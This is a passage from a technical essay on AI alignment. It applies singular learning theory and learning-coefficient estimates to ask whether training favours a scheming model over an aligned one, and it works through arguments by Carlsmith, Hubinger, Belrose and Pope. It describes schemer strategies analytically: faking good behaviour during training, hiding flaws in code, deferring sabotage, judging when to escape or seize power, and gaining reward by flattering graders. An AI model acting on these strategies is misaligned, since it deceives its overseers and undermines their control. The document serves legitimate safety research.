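For reinforcement learning, even a count of episodes does not determine n. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adapts the theory by replacing the loss with regret, which is how far the model's reward falls short of the best achievable. Reward has no natural unit, unlike loss, which is measured in nats. If developers double every reward, the regret also doubles, which affects the posterior in the same way as doubling the number of episodes.

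The derivation of n^(-λ) also assumed a fixed distribution of examples, but in reinforcement learning, changing the weights changes the model's actions and therefore the data it encounters. A schemer and a training saint that always act alike would generate the same data, but the weight settings near each would generate different data, and posterior mass also depends on those nearby settings.

When a model trains on unfiltered text that it wrote itself, its current weights already fit the text as well as any weights could, because no other predictions match a model's output better than its own. More of this text ties the weights more closely to what the model already does, without adding evidence about anything else. Filtering does add evidence, but a yes-or-no judgement on a text adds at most one bit, however many tokens the text contains.

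Developers may also train on the same data several times, but Bayesian inference counts each example once. Treating four passes as four times as much data would add 2 bits to the log-odds for each unit of Δλ and give four times the weight to any chance patterns in the sample.

The log-odds depend on n only through log n, which is 13.8 at 10⁶ examples and 29.9 at 10¹³. Because that is only a 2.2-fold increase, a tenfold error in Δλ matters much more than a tenfold error in n. The odds are more sensitive to n, and moving from 10⁶ to 10¹³ examples multiplies them by ten million for each unit of Δλ.

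### Is n large enough for the formula?

The formula holds in the limit of large n, and a network with about as many weights as examples may be far from that limit. A typical draw from the posterior has an excess loss of about λ/n, to which each weight that the data determine contributes about 1/(2n). The formula is reliable only if the loss has the same shape out where these draws lie as it has very close to the solution.

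Suppose a network has a trillion weights, half of them pinned, and trains on a trillion tokens. Then λ is 2.5 × 10¹¹, and a typical draw from the posterior is worse than the solution by 0.25 nats per token, which means it gives the correct tokens probabilities about 22 per cent lower on average. A model that much worse is not close to the solution, so the limiting exponent may not describe the volume of weights at that distance.

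The largest Pythia model in the study by Urdshals and colleagues has 6.9 billion weights. It was trained on 43 tokens per weight, but only one sequence per 47 weights. If it were fine-tuned on 100,000 examples, it would have 69,000 weights per example.

Having more weights than examples is not a problem in itself, because a solution may constrain only a few of the weights. Urdshals and colleagues cite Aghajanyan and colleagues, who fine-tuned a language model with 335 million weights by adjusting only 200 parameters and reached 90 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning. But the number of parameters that must be adjusted to reach a solution is not the same as the number of weights the solution constrains, and Urdshals and colleagues say the relation between the two is unclear.

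When the limit is far away, we need the exponent at the relevant amount of data. Let λ(t) be the exponent with which the mass around a solution is shrinking after t examples. The total fall in log mass is then

∫ λ(t) d(log t), with the integral running up to t = n

If λ(t) is constant, this gives the usual λ log n. But λ(t) keeps rising if the loss curves so gently in some directions that the data constrain them only after many samples.

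Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, measured how the exponent grows in Pythia-1B. They divided the model into 144 components: 128 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 16 multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. For a component whose loss is quadratic, with curvatures μ₁, μ₂ and so on, and a prior of width r centred on the trained weights, the exponent is

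λ(t) = ½ Σ t r² μᵢ / (1 + t r² μᵢ)

A direction adds almost 1/2 to λ(t) once its curvature is well above 1/(t r²), and very little before that. Ji and colleagues found curvatures of every size, with no gap between steep and flat directions. If there were only steep and flat directions, λ(t) would level off once the data had constrained the steep ones. Instead, as t r² went from 10⁴ to 10⁶, λ(t) grew about fifteenfold, roughly as (t r²)^0.6, and it was still growing at the end of that range.

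If λ(t) grows as t^0.6, the integral for the free energy is λ(n)/0.6, or about 1.7λ(n). The usual formula, λ(n) log n, would give 13.8λ(n) at a million examples, overstating the penalty about eightfold. The measurements come from a single task and the calculation assumes a quadratic loss, so eight is not a general correction. But λ(n) log n is too large whenever λ(t) is still rising, and using a higher limiting λ makes the error worse.

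The quadratic approximation was very accurate in the region where the model's predictions hardly changed. At t r² = 10⁴, higher-order terms contributed a median of only 0.03 per cent of the estimate. Features such as the flat bottom of w⁴, which distinguish singular learning theory from a simple count of curved directions, were therefore barely detectable at this scale.

### How researchers estimate λ

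Since a typical draw from the posterior has an excess loss of about λ/n, we can estimate λ by measuring the excess loss and multiplying by n. Lau and colleagues turned this into a practical estimator:

estimated λ = nβ × (average of L_n(w) − L_n(w*))

The average is over weights drawn from a distribution concentrated around the trained weights w*:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

We can check it on two of the earlier examples, ignoring γ. If the excess loss is w², its average under this distribution is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, its average is 1/(4nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/4.

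For a large network, researchers sample the weights with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a form of the Langevin sampling described earlier. SGLD starts from the trained weights, computes each step from a small batch of data, and adds a term that pulls the weights back towards w*.

Lowering β, the inverse temperature, lets the samples reach higher losses. Watanabe showed that setting β proportional to 1/log n makes the estimate unbiased in the limit of large n, but Urdshals and colleagues could not get stable estimates for Pythia at β = 1/log n.

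The localisation strength γ stops the samples from moving far along flat directions or into other solutions. If γ is too large, it holds the weights closer to w* than the loss alone would, and the estimate undercounts directions that the data constrain. For a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature μ contributes ½ nβμ/(nβμ + γ), which is close to the full ½ only if μ is well above γ/(nβ). Cullen and colleagues varied only the sampler's settings on a single trained model and found that the estimate changed linearly with log γ. An estimate of λ is therefore hard to interpret without the settings that produced it.

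Deep linear networks are useful for testing estimates of λ because their exact λ is known. These networks multiply an input by several matrices in turn, which is equivalent to multiplying it by a single matrix. Many combinations of matrices give the same product, so the solutions are highly degenerate. Lau and colleagues estimated λ accurately for networks with up to 100 million weights. *From Global to Local* compared five samplers on deep linear networks and found that a version of SGLD with a separate adaptive step size for each weight worked best.

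SGLD's success in estimating λ for deep linear networks does not guarantee success on other models. Standard proofs that SGLD converges require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with distance, and even deep linear networks break that condition. SGLD works on them anyway, and nobody has yet explained why. A language model's weights are also probably not at a minimum of the expected loss, and if nearby samples have lower loss, the estimate of λ can even be negative.

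Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, estimates λ without specifying the loss at the minimum. In the limit, nβ times the excess loss has both mean and variance λ, so we can estimate λ from how much the loss varies between sampled weights. But the loss on a small batch also varies by chance. Cai measures this noise by evaluating the same weights on several batches, then subtracts it from the variance. At one stage of training in small networks that classify handwritten digits, noise made up 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected variance.

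The corrected estimate isn't a true λ if the network is still on a slope. Cai shows that on a perfectly straight slope, the variance method gives a positive number and the older method gives the same number with a minus sign. Both numbers depend on how far the sampler can move. Cai tested the variance method on toy functions and digit classifiers, so we don't know how well it works on language models.

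### What the Pythia estimates mean

Urdshals and colleagues tested estimates of λ on language models by comparing them with how far the models could be compressed. They rounded each weight to one of a limited number of levels and found the critical number of levels, at which the loss had risen by 0.5 nats. A solution with a higher λ has less room for rounding errors. If the network has d weights and can tolerate an excess loss of ε, an informal argument gives

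bits needed per weight ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

The experiments used Pythia models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000 of training. For each model, the critical number of levels rose linearly with the estimated λ over a selected range of checkpoints, and the linear fit accounted for at least 98 per cent of the variation among them (R² ≥ 0.98).

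Other kinds of compression gave weaker evidence that models with a higher estimated λ are harder to compress. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones mostly showed this trend, but it levelled off late in the training of the 6.9-billion-weight model. Adding noise in proportion to each weight gave broadly the expected result, while adding the same amount of noise to every weight gave more complicated results. Removing attention heads produced curves too irregular to compare with λ.

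The estimated λ and the critical number of levels both tend to rise during training, so the close fit is less impressive than it looks. Plotting the number of levels against the training step gave similar curves. The experiment suggests that the estimates track some form of complexity within a training run, but it does not show that their absolute values are right.

The estimates of λ were only in the hundreds, although the largest model has about 500 times as many weights as the smallest. With λ = 300 and n = 3 × 10¹¹, λ log₂ n is about 11,000 bits, or 1.4 kilobytes, which is less than a page of plain text. Storing a language model's 6.9 billion weights at 16 bits each takes 110 billion bits. Some of the model's information could be in the constant term, stored with some tolerance for error in the weights, but a λ of 300 would still leave an implausibly small amount of finely tuned information.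 Urdshals and colleagues call such values unrealistic but offer little further argument.

The sampler's setting of nβ = 30 may explain this, because it gives the loss only as much influence as 30 examples would have. At that setting, an estimate of 300 means that the sampled weights had an average loss 10 nats higher than the trained weights. The paper defines loss per token, and Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly at random gives a loss of only 10.8 nats per token. An estimate above about 325 would therefore require samples that predict worse than random guessing, whatever the model's size. If the software instead added up the loss over each sequence, an estimate of 300 would mean a rise of only 0.005 nats per token, and the limit of 325 would not apply.

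On either reading, the estimate describes the posterior after a tiny amount of data. Using it at n = 3 × 10¹¹ assumes that the exponent stays the same while the data increase ten-billion-fold. If the exponent instead grew as the 0.6th power of the amount of data over that range, it would increase by a factor of a million. There is no good reason to expect such steady growth, but a measurement at nβ = 30 cannot rule it out.

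Ji and colleagues found a related problem when they used standard SGLD settings on Pythia-1B. The sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they localised the sampler strongly enough to prevent this, the samples reflected almost nothing but the prior. They therefore restricted their main measurements to weights that preserved the predictions.

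### Temperature as resolution

Chen and Murfet explain what an estimate at a low value of nβ can still measure. They break the distribution of text into patterns of different strengths, called modes. In the simplest case, a mode is a pair of tokens that always occur together, and its strength is the square root of the pair's probability. A pair with a probability of 1 in 100 has a strength of 0.1, and a pair with a probability of 1 in a million has a strength of 0.001. Leaving out the weakest modes gives a simplified version of the data.

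They prove that if the simplification barely changes the loss or its gradient anywhere the sampler goes, the estimated λ barely changes either. One term in their bound on the difference is 2nβB, where B is the largest change in the loss. If B is 0.001 nats, this term is only 0.02 at nβ = 10, but it is 20 at nβ = 10,000, so the weak patterns could affect the estimate there. At a low inverse temperature, the estimate therefore reflects only the strongest patterns in the data.

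This may also explain why the estimator gives stable results for language models that are not at a minimum of the true loss. A model's weights may be close to a minimum for the patterns it has already learned, even though it could still reduce its loss by learning rarer ones.

The theorem may not cover the settings researchers use. Chen and Murfet report nβ = 10 and γ = 300 for the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model, and at these values the theorem applies only if the largest curvature of the loss is below 30. They found no measurements of this curvature for large transformers, but a study of an image classifier with only 270,000 weights found a curvature of about 150.

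### Could an estimate detect a difference in goals?

Suppose a training saint and a schemer have the same training loss, but the saint's goal pins 50 more weights, so that Δλ = 25. With nβ = 30 and loss measured per token, those 50 weights add 25 to the estimate of λ only if varying them raises the average loss by 0.83 nats. On ordinary text, where few predictions depend on a model's goals, varying them would probably raise the loss much less. The estimate could then be almost the same for both models even though the true Δλ is 25.

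Raising nβ would improve the resolution but make sampling harder. When Ji and colleagues used a more careful sampler on seven components of Pythia-1B, most of the runs that failed their reliability checks had an inverse temperature of 10⁵ or more.

We could instead estimate λ on data where the goal matters more often. Ji and colleagues show that the exact λ does not change if we alter the frequency of each input by no more than a fixed factor. Making the relevant training inputs a thousand times more common would leave λ unchanged but make the weights that affect those inputs easier to detect. But the altered data must contain the same inputs as the training data. Adding inputs that never occur in training, which are the inputs on which a schemer and a training saint differ most, could give the wrong λ for the posterior odds formula.

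Researchers can also estimate λ for one component at a time, holding most of the network fixed. Ji and colleagues compared such estimates with the effect of removing each component on the model's ability to predict the next closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. They had already used removal experiments to identify 26 components that carry out this task. At the end of training, the rank correlation between the estimates and the removal effects across all 144 components was 0.64, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16.

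Changes in the number of pinned directions during training were also only weakly correlated with changes in the effect of removing a bracket component. The median correlation was 0.09 for the 26 bracket components, compared with 0.47 for the other 118. Ji and colleagues explain that a bracket component becomes more important mainly by acting more strongly along directions that the data have already pinned. λ does not measure this strength. For example, if a component outputs sθ and the correct value of θ is 1, the excess loss is ½s²(θ − 1)², so λ is 1/2 whether s is small or large. Similarly, a goal could gain much more influence over a model's behaviour without changing λ.

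We also can't find a network's λ by adding up the values for its parts. If the excess loss is (u + v)², each weight has λ = 1/2 when we hold the other fixed, but the two together have λ = 1/2 rather than 1, because an opposite change in v can cancel any change in u. The sum can also be too low. Suppose the output is a + b − ab and both weights are 1. Changing either weight alone leaves the output at 1, so each has λ = 0, but changing both alters the output, and together they have λ = 1/2. In Pythia-1B, the joint estimate for the eight attention heads in the first layer was 5.8 per cent lower than the sum of their separate estimates.

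Estimating Δλ for a goal would therefore require sampling all the relevant weights together, in two networks with the same training loss and different goals. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) already runs this kind of sampler on a larger model, a reward model (which scores the outputs of other models) built on the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2. It uses the samples to measure how the model responds to changes in its data, not to estimate λ. Estimating λ accurately enough to compare goals is harder than running the sampler, because a Δλ of 25 is only 8 per cent of an estimate of 300, and the estimate depends on β and γ.

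## What odds does this give a schemer's simpler goal?

The odds between a schemer and a training saint depend mainly on which weights each one pins. Nobody has measured this in a real network, so the four cases below apply the formula under different assumptions. These calculations are new and don't come from published work.

Let Δλ be the saint's λ minus the schemer's, so that a negative Δλ means the schemer is the more complex of the two. Let δ be the schemer's loss minus the saint's, in nats per example. Then

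log-odds for the schemer, in bits = Δλ log₂ n − nδ/0.693 + log₂ C

Unless a case says otherwise, the losses are equal and C = 1.

### Two goals that pin the same number of weights

Suppose each model stores its goal in 50 weights that pick out a concept in its world model. The saint's weights pick out honesty and the schemer's pick out gold coins. If small errors in any of these weights raise the loss, each goal adds 25 to λ, so Δλ is zero and more data doesn't change the odds.

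This could happen if a network makes a concept its goal by reusing the weights that represent it. Training would constrain those weights in both models, because both need the concept to make good predictions. Carlsmith thinks SGD may be able to reuse weights like this. *Wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty, may be a more complex concept than pleasure, but he sees no clear reason why a model that already understands both should need many more parameters to pursue *wabi-sabi* than to pursue pleasure.

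The odds can differ from 1 to 1 even when Δλ = 0. If the loss has four times the curvature around the saint's goal weights as around the schemer's, each of the saint's weights can move only half as far for the same increase in loss. Over 50 weights, that favours the schemer by 2⁵⁰ to 1. This advantage is part of the constant term, so it is the same at a million examples as at ten trillion.

### A 50-bit address stored with a margin

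Now suppose the saint's goal is a 50-bit address in the world model, and each bit is the sign of one weight. The schemer doesn't need an address, so those 50 weights can have any signs. Only half of each weight's range works for the saint, so the schemer is favoured by 2⁵⁰ to 1. Because the weights have a margin, Δλ is again zero and the rule of a factor of two per bit applies.

Carlsmith's upper limit was fifty bits, but another of his illustrations gives a much smaller number. He imagines the world model as a numbered database, with the specified goal at location 12,634 and reward-on-the-episode at location 35,364. Some goal that would motivate scheming might be among the first 100 entries. In binary, these locations take 14, 16 and at most 7 digits. If each digit costs one bit, the odds favour the schemer by at least 128 to 1 over the training saint and at least 512 to 1 over the reward-on-the-episode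 seeker. Carlsmith doubts that we should rely on this picture, but it shows how much the result depends on where the network stores the intended goal.

### Goal weights that training leaves free

In the third case, small errors in the saint's 50 goal weights raise the loss, but the schemer's goal weights can vary without affecting the loss, because a schemer whose goal is gold coins gives the same outputs in training as one whose goal is stamps. Δλ is 25, and the schemer leads by 498 bits at a million examples and 1,080 bits at 10¹³.

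This closely resembles the counting argument, which starts from the claim that Carlsmith puts at the centre of his report, that a very wide variety of goals would motivate scheming. To find the posterior mass of schemers as a class, we add up the mass over every setting of the goal weights. If all settings work equally well, the sum is simply the prior probability of those settings, which is 1. For the saint, only a narrow range of each weight survives, and the sum is about n^(-1/2) per weight. With 50 weights, the odds are therefore

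odds for the schemer ≈ f · n²⁵

where f is the share of settings that work for a schemer. The weights that specify the schemer's goal cancel out, as the bits did in Hubinger's sum over goals, except that each weight is worth ½ log₂ n bits instead of a fixed amount.

How far we can trust this case depends partly on f, the fraction of goal-weight settings that work. Some settings would give the model a goal that ends with the current episode, a goal that power would not help it achieve, or no coherent goal. If the model's good behaviour in training depended on its goal, it would do worse with those settings, so they don't count towards f. If one setting in a thousand works, the schemer loses 10 bits of its advantage. If each of the 50 weights has to stay within a tenth of its range, it loses 166 bits, which leaves an advantage of 332 bits at a million examples and 914 at 10¹³. An f of about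 10⁻¹⁵⁰ would cancel the whole advantage at a million examples.

A value of f close to 1 would raise a different problem. Carlsmith notes that a model could store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of working it out each time, and that SGD might then keep the conclusion and remove the goals that led to it. The old goal weights would be free to take any value in their range, because nothing would depend on them. But at many of those values the model would not be a schemer, since it would do well in training without any plan to gain power. The free region counts towards scheming only where a long-term goal is still present. If that goal also drives the model's behaviour, the region can't include settings where the goal would stop driving it.

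The schemer's goal weights may also not be completely free, since its exact goal could affect how hard it tries in training or how it divides its attention between the task and its plans. Suppose the loss rises with the square of the error in each goal weight, but a billion times more slowly for a schemer than for a saint. Up to about a billion examples, the data hardly constrain the schemer's weights, and its lead grows as before. After that, the data narrow both sets of weights at the same rate, and the lead levels off at about 747 bits. In the limit of large n, the data constrain 50 weights in both models, so the exact Δλ is zero and the schemer's lead appears in the constant term.

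The result depends just as much on how tightly training constrains the saint's goal. If the saint's goal weights affect only one example in a million, the relevant n falls from 10¹³ to 10⁷, and the schemer's lead is 581 bits instead of 1,080. If the saint's goal has a wide margin, the third case becomes the second, and the lead is only about 50 bits.

### Why the number of goals adds only a constant

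The third case's advantage comes from free weights, not from having many goals to choose from. Suppose a goal weight between −1 and 1 has N evenly spaced values that work for a schemer and only one that works for a saint. Near each value, the loss rises with the square of the distance from it. Once n is large, the posterior mass forms a narrow peak around each value, and all the peaks shrink at the same rate. Schemers as a class then keep N times the saint's mass as more data arrives.

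When n is small, the peaks overlap and the weight is effectively a free parameter. Neighbouring values are 2/N apart and each peak is roughly 1/√n wide, so the peaks separate when n is around N². With a million goals, that takes about a trillion examples. Until then the schemers' odds grow roughly as √n, and afterwards they stay at a million to one, or about 20 bits.

If all 2⁵⁰ concepts in Carlsmith's world model were suitable goals, but each occupied an isolated point in the space of goal weights, the number of goals would give schemers at most 50 bits. The 498 bits in the third case require each goal to fill a region where the weights can move in all 50 directions without raising the loss. The number of such regions affects the constant f, while the number of free directions determines Δλ.

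This distinction also helps answer an objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Belrose and Pope construct a parallel argument that neural networks should always overfit, meaning they should fit the training data and fail on everything else. Their example is a network that learns four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that answers those 992 correctly gets most of the others wrong. If the number of functions determined the outcome, the network would almost certainly fail to learn addition, but in practice it succeeds.

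This mistake doesn't affect the free-energy formula, which measures volumes of weights rather than counting functions. A network that memorises 992 separate answers may have to fix weights for each one, while a network that adds can use the same weights for all of them. The network that adds can therefore have the lower λ, even though functions like its own are vastly outnumbered. Belrose and Pope's example is a good reason to reject an argument that only counts goals, but it doesn't refute the third case, where the schemer's advantage comes from weights that training leaves free.

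In his reply to the essay, Carlsmith defends a looser version of the counting argument for situations where we know little about SGD's biases. If a city has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, and all we know about Bob is that he ate out on Saturday, we should think there is a substantial chance that he ate Chinese food. But Carlsmith agrees that the number of restaurants would matter much less if we learned that Bob loved Mexican food. The formula gives us this kind of information about SGD, to the extent that SGD resembles Bayesian inference. Having ten times as many restaurants would shift the odds by 3.3 bits, while a single extra pinned weight shifts them by 10 bits at a million examples.

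### Extra reasoning can reverse the sign

Pope has objected that scheming requires more computation than honesty. A schemer has to hold a long-term goal, reason from that goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training, work out how to do well, and then do it. An honest model needs only the last two steps. Each additional computation requires circuits, which constrain the weights. Pope thinks that requiring some weights to implement a goal and the reasoning around it rules out far more weight settings than the variety of possible goals adds.

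In the formula, this changes Δλ to

Δλ = ½ × (weights that only the saint pins − weights that only the schemer pins)

Suppose the saint still pins 50 goal weights that the schemer leaves free, but the schemer's extra reasoning pins 60 weights that the saint can leave free. The schemer then pins a net ten more weights, which makes Δλ −5 and reverses its advantage. The odds are 100 bits against the schemer at a million examples and 216 bits at 10¹³.

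Pope illustrates the objection with an image generator that creates a picture of a llama in its early layers, then deletes it and draws what the user asked for. Making any llama constrains the weights, so far more networks have early layers that produce nothing in particular. A naive count would wrongly suggest that most image generators make and delete a llama, because there are many possible llamas.

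The count in the example is right, but the example differs from scheming because the network deletes the llama, so changing the weights that draw it doesn't change the loss. The llama networks are therefore a small part of a larger flat region, and their rarity adds only a fixed penalty to the constant term. By contrast, if a schemer does well in training only because of its reasoning, damage to that reasoning raises the loss. Training then constrains any weights that have to be precise for the reasoning to work, and the penalty grows with log n. This difference strengthens Pope's objection to scheming, although he has defended the comparison as exact.

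Hubinger replied that the comparison leaves out work the other models have to do. Figuring out how to do well in training is hard, and scheming might be an easy way to get a model to do it. A model that seeks good results in training for their own sake may need a built-in specification of what counts as a good result, and an aligned model has to work out what alignment requires. A schemer can derive both from almost any long-term goal. If a specification pinned 200 weights and the schemer's reasoning pinned 60, Δλ would be +70.

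Both positions fit the same equation. A model that can already plan for long-term projects needs little new machinery to plan for its own, and the weights it uses for ordinary planning cancel out of Δλ. The difference then comes from the weights that connect that planning to a hidden goal and keep the goal from interfering with the task. Belrose and Pope expect this extra machinery to be substantial, because they doubt that training builds a general-purpose planner that could serve any goal. Neither side has estimated how many weights it would take, and Δλ could have either sign.

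Pope also argues that networks prefer short, parallel computations to long chains of reasoning, because parallel circuits can be arranged in more ways. For example, suppose a network has 100 layers and each step can happen in any layer, as long as the steps stay in order. A chain of 20 steps can be arranged in about 5 × 10²⁰ ways, and two separate chains of 10 steps in about 3 × 10²⁶. The parallel version has roughly 560,000 times as many arrangements, a 19-bit advantage. If scheming requires longer chains of reasoning, this puts it at a further disadvantage, but like the number of goals, the number of arrangements only adds a constant that doesn't grow with n.

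### Do program lengths apply to networks?

If we could determine Δλ from a program's length, we would not need to count pinned weights. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Belrose and Hubinger disagreed about whether we can learn anything about neural networks from arguments based on program length.

Hubinger objected that the essay counts the wrong things. Suppose some data points lie on a line. Many programs implement that line, because we can take the shortest one and fill the unused space with anything we like. Counting these programs can favour the line over memorising the points, and so lead us to predict that learners will generalise. If we instead count the line only once, there seem to be many more ways to memorise the points, since a model that memorises can do anything elsewhere. Hubinger argued that a sound counting argument for scheming has to count programs in this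 way too.

Belrose answered that deep learning adjusts the parameters of a circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed in advance, rather than searching over programs of different lengths. Belrose argued that if Solomonoff's prior implies that learners will scheme, that is a reason not to use it as a model of deep learning. Hubinger said it was easy to restrict the argument to algorithms of a fixed size, and that he used the formal version to check the logic of counting arguments, not as strong evidence that networks will scheme.

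They disagreed less about what a better argument would look like. Hubinger accepted counting settings of a network's actual parameters, but thought researchers don't understand parameter space well enough to do it effectively. Belrose said the correct calculation would weight those settings by the distribution from which developers draw a network's initial parameters, but wouldn't call that a counting argument because it doesn't assume that all possibilities are equally likely.

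The free-energy formula is a calculation of this kind, with the initial distribution as its prior. It supports both Hubinger's point that parts of a model that make no difference cancel out and Belrose's point that program length is the wrong measure. The exchange therefore does not determine the sign or size of Δλ.

### A simple misaligned solution with a higher loss

*You Are What You Eat* explains how the simple, misaligned solution described earlier might arise. Suppose developers write a constitution and thousands of pages of guidance that specify the right behaviour perfectly. A model may need to represent many special cases and fine moral distinctions to follow all this guidance. A simpler model could follow a rule of thumb that satisfies the guidance on most training inputs without adopting the guidance's purpose.

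Suppose the rule of thumb leaves 2,000 more weights free, which gives Δλ = 1,000. Suppose it also fails on one training example in a million, adding one nat of loss each time. By the break-even condition, the misaligned model remains more probable until n reaches about 24 billion.

To apply this to actual training, *You Are What You Eat* assumes that the solutions SGD favors change over training steps much as the solutions the posterior favors change with n. Training might then pass through the misaligned solution on the way to the aligned one, or stop at the misaligned one. The paper cites Carroll and colleagues' transformers as evidence that training can follow such a path, though as we saw, their results support only the order of the two solutions, not the timing. The paper also warns that compressing a model after training, for example to run it on a phone, tends to trade some performance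 for simplicity, which could make the problem worse.

A schemer may make no mistakes on the training distribution, so more data would help only if it included situations in which the schemer and the aligned model behave differently. But a competent schemer would try to behave well in any situation that might be part of its training.

### Do schemers tie on training loss?

The third case depends on a tie or near tie. Carlsmith describes three kinds of extra reasoning that could prevent this. A schemer must decide that doing well in training serves its goal, and must check whether the time has come to escape or seize power. It may also try to undermine its developers while still under their control, for example by hiding flaws in the code it writes.

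If a schemer's undermining departs from the behaviour that training rewards, it lowers the schemer's reward by definition, so the schemer can't tie. Carlsmith compares this with a spy in the Manhattan Project, who can behave exactly like a loyal employee if he only has to keep his cover, but not if he is also trying to sabotage the work. A patient schemer could instead save its sabotage for later, though it might meanwhile help its developers build better defences.

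The other two kinds of reasoning are harder to avoid. Carlsmith makes a rough estimate for a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to do well in training takes at least ten of those steps, and the model can't start on its task until it has decided, then it loses about 0.1 per cent of its computation. He generously estimated that a simpler goal saves 0.0001 per cent of the parameters. He therefore guesses that the extra reasoning hurts a schemer more than the simpler goal helps it, and he takes the same view in his reply to Belrose and Pope. But he calls the calculation hazy. It may not apply to a model that can remember its decision, or can reason about its plans while it works on the task.

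Carlsmith adds that both effects may be too small to matter in practice. Developers' choices, such as stopping training early or changing how much room a model has to write out its reasoning, could easily make a bigger difference. We can make this more precise with the break-even loss gap, at least for a Bayesian learner. Suppose, for illustration, that the lost computation raises the schemer's loss by 10⁻⁵ nats per example. Over a million examples, this lowers the schemer's log odds by 14 bits, which hardly affects the lead of 498 bits it gets from Δλ = 25. Over a billion examples, the reduction is about 14,000 bits, against a lead of 747. The saint overtakes the schemer at about 44 million examples. If the schemer's only advantage is a fixed 50 bits, the saint overtakes it at about 3.5 million.

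Occasional mistakes have a similar effect. Suppose a schemer sometimes mistakes a training example for a real chance to escape, and gives the correct output a probability of one in a million. Each such mistake lowers the schemer's log-likelihood by about 20 bits. With Δλ = 25, about 25 mistakes in a million examples would cancel its lead. In 10¹³ examples, about 54 would be enough, or one in every 185 billion.

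It would therefore be very hard for a schemer to match a saint's loss over a dataset as large as those used to train language models on text. Such a model can nearly always use more computation to improve its predictions, so spending some of it on scheming should make its predictions worse. A tie is more plausible in later stages of training, when the model may already do some tasks as well as the grading can measure and have computation to spare. The datasets are also smaller. With 100,000 fine-tuning examples and Δλ = 25, the schemer still has the higher posterior odds if its loss exceeds the saint's by up to 0.0029 nats per example. A model may also acquire its goals in these later stages, but we have the least reason to trust a formula that assumes large n there.

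The loss gap can also favour the schemer. If graders sometimes reward flattery or a convincing mistake, a schemer that predicts their judgements will give the answer they reward, while a model with the goal its developers intended will give the honest answer and score lower. The schemer's advantage over the intended model grows in proportion to n. A gap of one millionth of a nat per example amounts to 14 million bits at 10¹³ examples, far more than any plausible penalty for 60 extra pinned weights. The schemer has no such advantage over a training saint, which pursues the goal that training actually specifies.

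The next table gives the schemer's log-odds in bits for these cases. A positive loss gap means the schemer has the higher loss. The rule-of-thumb row compares a misaligned model that is not a schemer with an aligned one, and the last row compares a schemer with the intended model.

| Case | Δλ | Loss gap (nats) | n = 10⁶ | n = 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both goals pin the same number of weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
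| Saint needs a 50-bit address, stored with a margin | 0 | 0 | +50 | +50 |
| Saint pins 50 weights that the schemer leaves free | 25 | 0 | +498 | +1,080 |
| The same, but each free weight has a tenth of its range | 25 | 0 | +332 | +914 |
| The same, with full range and costly extra reasoning | 25 | 10⁻⁵ | +484 | −144 million |
| Schemer's reasoning pins 60 other weights | −5 | 0 | −100 | −216 |
| Rule of thumb that fails once in a million examples | 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | +19,930 | −14 million |
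| Schemer pins 60 other weights, but grading is flawed | −5 | −10⁻⁶ | −98 | +14 million |
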